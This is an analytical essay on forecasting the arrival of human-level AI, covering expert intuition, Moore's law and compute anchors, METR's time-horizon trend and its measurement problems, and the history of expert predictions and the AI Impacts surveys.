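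Feedback on forecasts of next year's test scores is slower. A researcher who writes down a forecast for each of ten tests gets ten results a year, and these are seldom independent. Many researchers never write their forecasts down, so they can misremember what they expected. Developers also stop using tests that have become too easy, and the replacements behave differently. But last year's scores are a helpful guide, and company researchers may already have seen some of the results they are forecasting. A forecast from someone who has tested an unreleased model deserves more trust than an outsider's, although the insider may be reporting what they saw more than using skill at forecasting.

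Researchers get very little feedback on their predicted dates for named milestones, such as the first AI proof of a famous conjecture. Sutskever waited three years to learn that he was wrong about theorems and programming competitions, and by then AI research had changed so much that the lesson may have been of little use. Each milestone also differs from the last. Amodei says that predicting when a particular ability will appear is very hard even when the average error is falling smoothly, just as the weather on one day is harder to predict than a season's average. Insiders may notice early signs of a milestone that is a few months away, but there is little reason to think they can do so for one that is ten years away.

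The only feedback anyone has had on predicted dates for human-level AI is that some were too early. Armstrong and Sotala find that only one condition on their list clearly favours forecasters of human-level AI, which is that people expect these forecasters to make mistakes. Kahneman and Klein hold that without a chance to learn, an intuition can be correct only by luck.

A defender could answer that researchers have learned about AI progress in general, and that human-level AI will come from the same kind of progress. This may be true, but it needs support beyond researchers' intuition, because nobody has had the chance to learn whether skill at judging experiments carries over to judging when AI will match workers.

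There might be reliable cues to when human-level AI will arrive, such as steady improvement on longer and longer tasks, whereas Kahneman and Klein think there are none for distant political events. Nobody has been able to learn from experience how to read such cues in AI, but if they exist, an explicit model that used them might work where intuition doesn't.

Kahneman and Klein find that formulas often outperform experts when cues are weak. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, mechanical predictions were more accurate than clinicians' predictions in 63, about as accurate in 65, and less accurate in only 8. But building a good formula requires similar past cases and a clear measure of the outcome. Forecasters of human-level AI have no such cases and disagree about how to measure the outcome.

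### Optimists and company leaders

Even knowledgeable researchers may give dates that are too early because of who goes into AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that forecasts depend partly on knowledge and partly on temperament, and that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join the field. Those who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to work on it directly. In a collection of past predictions, the median date from AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers.

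Forecasters can't reliably correct for AGI researchers' bias because they know its likely direction but not its size. AI Impacts accepts that AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they know more. Suppose AGI researchers predict human-level AI by 2045 and other AI researchers predict it by 2065. If the whole gap comes from temperament, the AGI researchers' date should move later by up to twenty years, but if it comes from knowledge, the date needn't move at all.

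Correcting researchers' forecasts for optimism can also make them worse. 80,000 Hours notes that published researchers' estimates have historically been too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do. Anyone who had moved those researchers' dates later to allow for optimism would have added to the error. If the researchers were optimists by temperament, something else outweighed it.

Company leaders also have a commercial interest in bold forecasts. The defender's answer is that having an interest does not remove information. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and then a company leader predicts that it will. If he would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise her estimate:

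(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

If he would say it just as often either way, her estimate should stay at 20%. A biased forecaster is therefore still worth hearing, as long as what he says depends partly on what he sees. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* doubts that it always does, pointing out that Musk said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. After a few repetitions, a listener learns almost nothing about the cars from such a forecast.

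Commercial interest can favour cautious forecasts. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* notes that revenue predictions for OpenAI and Anthropic have consistently been too low, and suggests that the companies choose figures they know they can beat. Unlike most AGI forecasts, though, revenue forecasts have a deadline that investors will check.

Private statements are an imperfect guide to what company researchers believe. Sutskever's emails were at least as bold as most public forecasts of the time, which suggests that he meant what he said. But he may have had a reason to sound bold, since he was writing to one of OpenAI's main backers and the July 2017 email also called for increasing OpenAI's stock of AI chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible.

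## The case for extending measured trends instead

A forecaster can extend a measured trend without a theory of intelligence or a researcher's intuition, and anyone with the same measurements can check the result. But measurements alone don't show whether the trend will last or whether the forecaster has measured the right thing.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that his observation held up for more than fifty years.

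Intel's first microprocessor, sold in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years until 2021 gives about 77 billion (2,300 × 2²⁵). Apple's M1 Max chip, released in 2021, had 57 billion, which put it about ten months behind that trend.

Nobody in 1971 could have explained how engineers would manage this, because most of the techniques had yet to be invented. Chipmakers wanted smaller transistors because they made computing cheaper, but that alone doesn't explain such a steady rate. The rate was steady partly because chipmakers came to treat Moore's law as a timetable. From the 1990s they published joint roadmaps of what each generation of chips would require, which helped make the forecast come true. Something similar may be happening in AI. The Indian Express reports that AI companies compete for the best score on METR's chart of task lengths, and that they have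 spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that task lengths will keep rising.

### Comparing computers with brains

Moore's law is a forecast about chips. To use it to predict when AI will reach human level, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computing that requires. Forecasters have usually assumed it requires as much as the brain does.

In 1997 Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to match the processing done by the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gave him 10¹⁴ operations a second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected a personal computer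 to reach that by about 2020.

These estimates differ by a factor of 200. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 200-fold in about fifteen years, so the estimates give dates about fifteen years apart. When growth is exponential, even a large error in estimating the amount of computing power needed shifts the predicted date by much less.

The more serious problem is that forecasts based on hardware assume the software will follow soon after, an assumption that Armstrong and Sotala complained forecasters seldom defend. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in about 2005 and Kurzweil's by 2013, but nobody had software that could use them to match a person.

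Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Biological Anchors" dealt with part of this problem by estimating how much computation it would take to *train* a system. The lowest estimate, 10²⁴ operations, was the amount a brain performs while a person grows up, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years). The highest, about 10⁴¹, was the amount all our ancestors' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Several estimates in between were for training a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain. Cotra gave each estimate a probability, then used trends in computing prices, spending, and algorithmic efficiency to project when somebody could afford that much computation.

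Her central estimate for the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. By then Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That was more than the smallest estimate, but PaLM was nowhere near matching an educated adult.

Scott Alexander reviewed the report in 2026. He found that most of its assumptions had held up, but that its date now looked far too late, mainly because of one number. This was algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra relied on a study of image recognition by two OpenAI researchers, who had found that the necessary computation halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on harder tasks, with a halving time of two to three years. The research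 group Epoch AI later estimated about eight months for language models. Over ten years the difference is enormous:

| Halving time | Reduction in computation after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years (the middle of Cotra's range) | 16-fold |
| 16 months (the image recognition study) | about 180-fold |
| 8 months (the later estimate) | about 33,000-fold |

Alexander does not much blame Cotra for this, because that study was the only one available. He argues that her date would still have been much too late even if she had rounded the study's figure the other way. One of his readers suspected that social pressure had shaped the result, since a date in the 2030s would have sounded absurd in 2020. The reader pointed out that Cotra's revision two years later changed about five assumptions, and none of the changes was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander had considered social pressure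 as an explanation but came to believe it less as he looked into the details. Either way, a forecaster could reasonably have set many of the report's assumptions differently, and an exponential trend magnifies an error in any growth rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to measure what AI systems can do by how long the same work takes people. The method doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain.

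The measurement starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. The tasks have to vary far more in length than those in ordinary tests, because the chart goes back to GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. One has 66 tiny steps that each take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, while another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

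To put all the tasks on one scale, METR pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals have never seen the project, and would probably be quicker if they worked on it every day.

METR then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If *L* is the length of a task, the curve has the form

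chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^*b*)

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *L* equals *H* the chance is exactly one half, so *H* is the system's 50% time horizon. METR also reports the length at which the chance is 80%, which is always shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time.

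GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours, but its success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These lengths are based on how long a person takes, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster.

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential trend. METR first did this in March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and again found a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

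### From the trend to a date

If the horizon is now *T*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

*T* = *T*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

and the wait until it reaches some length *T* is *d* × log₂(*T*/*T*₀).

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 5.4 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI will reach a working month in about 22 months, in early 2028. If it doubles every seven months, that will take 38 months, until the middle of 2029. The starting point matters less than the doubling time, since starting from 3.1 hours instead of 4 would only lengthen the waits to 23 and 40 months.

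The choice of success rate matters more. At 50%, Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A curve with *b* = 1 passes through both figures, since 1 / (1 + 4/16) is 80%. The same curve gives a 99% chance of success only on tasks shorter than about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately, but it expects them to follow a similar trend. On that assumption, the waits from May 2026 until AI can do month-long tasks are:

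| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling takes 89 days | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 10 | 29 months | 40 months | 70 months |

One model's results and one formula give dates ranging from March 2027 to March 2032. An employer might accept a 50% success rate if mistakes are cheap and easy to spot, but would want at least 99% from payroll software. The chart doesn't show which rate a forecaster should use.

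Even so, a five-year range is far narrower than the gap of about seventy years between Hassabis's date and the surveyed researchers' date for full automation of labour. The comparison makes METR's method look better than it is, because its dates are for month-long software tasks, and an AI that can do those may not be able to do a whole job.

### When a trend breaks

Trends do end, and a forecaster may have no warning. The clock speed of processors rose exponentially for decades alongside the number of transistors, then stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. In 2000 the two trends looked equally reliable, but extending them for twenty years would have given a roughly correct transistor count and a clock speed that was far too high. Engineers who understood how heat and voltage limit a transistor had some chance of predicting which trend would last,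 which supports the critic's claim that a reliable date requires a theory.

METR's data can't rule out a similar stall. An exponential fits the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential early on, before it levels off. METR points out that if it fitted such a curve now, tiny changes in the data would produce completely different ceilings.

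A forecaster can allow for a break without predicting one. The trend in horizons had lasted about seven years by May 2026. Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that Alexander applied to new paradigms, gave it about a 20% chance of ending within the next 22 months and a 30% chance of ending within 38. These estimates are crude, but using them answers the critic better than treating the trend as certain or discarding it.

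There is also some evidence that progress in AI doesn't depend on any single technique. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to solve problems and be useful. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved at pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress came from the later training, including the switch to models that reason at length. The time horizon kept growing through this change of method, much as Moore's law held through many changes in how companies make chips.

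Trends can also speed up. In an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR found that the company's models' scores on a broad index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in the computation used for training had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

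If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two, and the waits in the table would roughly halve. Whether to extend the old rate, the new one or a still faster one depends on what caused the change. The rate may keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development, but a speedup driven by spending is less likely to last, because spending can't grow much faster than the economy for long. So forecasters can extend a steady trend without knowing its cause, but they need at least a rough causal theory once the rate changes.

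### Judgement in the choice of measure

A forecaster also has to decide which trend to extend, and different measures of the same models can tell very different stories. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so that lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it takes no account of later training. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

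| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Someone extending the trend in loss from GPT-4o to o3 would have concluded that progress had stopped, but the index showed rapid progress. Naam quotes a rule of thumb that five points on a similar index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the 22-point gain would be more than four doublings. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-best index score. Zvi also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A smooth trend in loss therefore does little to help forecasters predict when particular abilities will appear, unless they also know how loss relates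 to those abilities.

METR's measure is closer to what people want to know, but several critics doubt that human working time is a good metric. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, calls the premise flawed because the time people need is a strange way to measure how hard a problem is for a machine. Moravec's paradox is a good reason for this doubt. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

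Fithian's 2026 reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly harder than those taking two minutes. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached about 40. This may explain some of the speed-up that METR found in recent years. If so, the shortest doubling times are the least safe to extend.

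*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, which nobody outside METR can check.

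If the horizon doubles every four months, overstating or understating it by a factor of 2.3 moves a date by about five months. The errors for the latest models may be larger. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so the tasks gave little evidence of its upper limit. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the length of the others.

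In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster who wants one trend line has to decide how much such tasks should count.

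The choice of success rate looks even more important in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so at a success rate of only 23%, the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

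Naam reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data by using an 80% success threshold. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes, and about 9 minutes from similar Google data. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If both horizons grew at the same rate, doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations, so the gap is widening. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If they diverge on real work, a forecaster can't choose one threshold and assume that the other will be reached after a fixed delay.

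### Gaps in the public record

Many forecasts relate AI ability to training compute, but there is little published evidence to base them on. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast but ended up auditing the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Training compute estimates exist for 43 of them and METR horizons for 26, but only 7 have both. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to disclose enough for a compute estimate, but METR had measured none of the 35 in the sample. It had measured most of the 27 closed models, but 19 of the 27 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026.

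Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive results came from METR's programme. Those 52 share tasks, methods and possible mistakes, so they can't confirm one another as well as independent studies could.

Changes to the test also affect the measured trend. For the seven models scored on both versions of METR's tasks, one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. At that ratio, the doubling time since 2023 would fall from 165 days on the old version to 137 on the new one, close to the 131 that METR reported. Much of the apparent speed-up between the two versions therefore came from the change of tasks. The ratio itself is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 31 models instead of seven.

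The 62 systems are a selection, and AI companies have much fuller private records. Costa accepts that a forecast based on release dates can be useful without any compute data, but recommends that forecasters state which version of which test a predicted date depends on and widen their ranges to allow for changes in the test.

Some existing compute estimates are probably wrong. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many considerably fewer, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, his co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point and added that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers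 only "most" models.

Overestimating the compute used to train a model makes better algorithms look less important than they are. Suppose a new model performs as well as one built with 2020 methods and 10²⁸ operations. If outsiders think it used 10²⁷, they will conclude that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 10. If it really used 10²⁶, the factor was 100. Cotra also underestimated the contribution of algorithms. A forecaster who makes this mistake may still get total progress right for a while, because overstating one factor can offset understating the other. The error matters when the two grow at different rates. If money or electricity ran short and training runs stopped growing, the forecaster would expect progress to slow sharply, when most of it might continue. McCandlish expects progress may even speed up without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more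 of the research on algorithms.

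## Expert predictions from the 1950s to the surveys of the 2020s

METR's trend starts in 2019, but researchers have been predicting the arrival date of human-level AI since the field began. Some of those dates passed decades ago, so we should be able to use them to test expert judgement, but the result depends heavily on whose predictions people have kept and how they have counted them.

### Simon, Minsky and Michie's poll

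In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer could fool the average questioner into thinking it was human about 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. No program could do that convincingly by 2000, though chatbots later could. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years later than they had predicted.

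Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The boldest prediction appeared in a 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

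Other computer scientists made more cautious predictions than these, which people usually cite as evidence that AI researchers have always been wildly optimistic. In 1973 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He had asked them how long it would take computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Nearly all said at least twenty years, and most said fifty years or more.

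Fifty years from 1973 was 2023, which may still prove too early, but that forecast is very different from Simon's. The poll shows that Minsky's reported view was far from typical by the early 1970s. It doesn't show what the average researcher believed in 1965, since several disappointments in the late 1960s may have lowered expectations.

People remember Simon and Minsky partly because both men were famous and partly because a bold prediction that fails makes a better story than a cautious guess of "more than fifty years". Any large group will also contain someone bold. Suppose the guesses of 67 researchers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a typical guess of fifty years and about two thirds of the guesses within a factor of 2.5 of that. The boldest researcher will then usually say about six years, and a journalist who wants a striking quotation will go to that person.

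### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala tried to replace the anecdotes with data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had searched literature dating back to the 1950s and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI comparable to a human mind. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year and used these dates to test two popular beliefs about such predictions.

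The data didn't support the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. There was support for the idea that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away, since waits of that length were the most common. If forecasters in the 1970s and the 2000s both say "about twenty years", their answer probably depends more on what sounds reasonable than on the state of the research.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predicted dates looked no different from non-experts', came from a spreadsheet error. If true, it would be powerful evidence against expert intuition. AI Impacts noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. The data did record how each person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry covered 62 predictions, exactly the number Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts, and the other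 33 matched their number of non-experts. Both men agreed that they had made the error.

The label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who relied on unexplained intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts. Marcus Hutter, who helped develop the theory of universal intelligence, was classed as a non-expert, and the journalist Darrach as an expert. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were in both groups because each gave reasons for only some of his predictions. AI Impacts found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, so sorting by this label overlaps quite a lot with sorting by actual expertise, but not enough to support a conclusion about experts.

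Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, and people outside the field were the most sceptical. The researchers didn't necessarily know more, since optimists may be more likely to join the field. AGI researchers' predictions also look much more like those of futurists than those of other AI researchers, which would be unexpected if they based their dates on technical knowledge. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, so these differences may not be reliable.

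The clustering remains after the correction because it never depended on who was an expert. Every group except "everyone else" still chose 10 to 25 years more often than other waits. The finding that experts contradict one another also holds. The mistaken comparison unintentionally showed that predictions with stated reasons have much the same dates as predictions without them. AI Impacts doesn't find this surprising, since Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly changes whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

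Armstrong and Sotala also found that current predictions looked like past predictions that had failed. This is weaker evidence against current predictions than it seems, because a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 42 years. Most of Michie's respondents gave dates that had not yet passed, so they couldn't have been proved wrong, however bad their judgement was. And until human-level AI arrives, no prediction of its date can be proved right or too late.

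Checking only predictions whose dates have passed can be misleading. Suppose that in 1970 five researchers predicted human-level AI for 1990 and five predicted it for 2030, and that it does arrive in 2030. Anyone checking in 2012 would count only the five predictions for 1990, all of them too early. The field would appear to have been wrong every time, though half the researchers were exactly right. A fair assessment includes everyone who answered the same question at the same time, even those whose predicted dates are still in the future.

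### Four surveys of published researchers

The AI Impacts surveys come much closer to this. Katja Grace ran the first in 2016 and has led three more, with nearly identical questions. She and her colleagues invite every author they can reach from the chosen venues, so they don't have to decide who counts as an expert. They used two venues in 2016 and 2022, and have used six since 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that authors from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

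The dates in the table are when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance:

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Other accounts differ by a year or two on some of the early dates. For the latest round, Portfolio reports that the organisers analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies, after removing people they had invited by mistake.

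A 10% response rate distorts a survey's result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the 2023 survey tried to prevent this by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and offering about $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because they disliked the questions.

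The organisers also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely than average to take part, and those who did expected HLMI sooner than the other participants. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date, but this correction is small compared with the other problems.

Over eight years the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Most of that fall came in one step. The predicted date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3, and then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in those months and were real evidence, but it is hard to believe that they were thirteen times as informative as everything researchers had seen in the previous six years. Many respondents probably updated their long-term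 forecasts only once everyone was talking about the evidence, rather than as it came in.

### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability for each of three fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time. They then average all the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that the event will have happened by year *t*, and there are *N* people, the combined forecast is

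*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*_*N*(*t*)) / *N*

and the published date is the year when *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

Averaging the respondents' answers in years directly would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in 2023 the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

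Averaging probabilities also has a drawback, because the result may not match anybody's opinion. If four researchers out of ten give an event a 95% chance by 2050 and the other six give it 5%, the average is 41%, which is far from anyone's estimate. Something like this happened with full automation. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. The combined date of 2116 is roughly a balance between the two groups, and few people in either would give it as their own estimate.

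The fitted curves also introduce errors, because the organisers used a type of curve that can match two points exactly but not always three. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves, and the combined date hardly changed.

The choice of average matters much more. Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations questions, took the median probability for each year, and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and recommends quoting the range rather than a single year. He also found that the HLMI date had received far more publicity than the full automation date, so readers who knew only the headline had seen the earlier of the two dates.

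### What changes when the wording changes

The form of the question makes a large difference. In 2023, people who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The organisers had seen a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The raw median answers that Adamczewski extracted show the effect without any curves or averaging:

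| Question in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

The typical respondent put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at either 50% or 30%, depending on which half of the sample they were in. One possible reason is that people who see a list of 10, 20 and 40 years take it as a hint about what range is sensible.

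But the difference between the columns is larger. In all four surveys, the respondents put full automation decades later than HLMI. It should if anything come slightly earlier, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, including any that aren't part of somebody's job.

Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this the weirdest part of the exercise. Taken literally, the answers imply that AI will be able to do everything better than people, including AI research, two or more generations before it can do every job.

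In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 others answered the one about full automation, so no individual had to hold both views. The organisers assigned people to the questions at random, which makes the two groups alike apart from small chance differences. The gap between their answers must therefore come from the questions.

The questions differed in several ways. For example, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But this could explain the gap only if respondents thought a catastrophe would probably halt science by the middle of the century, and hardly anyone thinks that. Adamczewski's figures give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, assuming no disruption, and a 20% chance of full automation by 2051. If *d* is the chance of a major disruption, the chance of full automation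 by 2051 should be at least (1 − *d*) × 50%. For that to be as low as 20%, *d* must be at least 60%.

The questions asked before the final one may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, or about the job that seemed hardest to automate, is already thinking of difficult cases. The question about "every task" is abstract, and respondents can answer it without picturing any particular task.

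Respondents may also have thought about adoption despite instructions to ignore it. Questions about jobs are more likely than questions about tasks to bring to mind unions, licences and customers who prefer a human. The only specific differences that Grace and colleagues say might matter are the order of the questions and the missing assumption about disruption.

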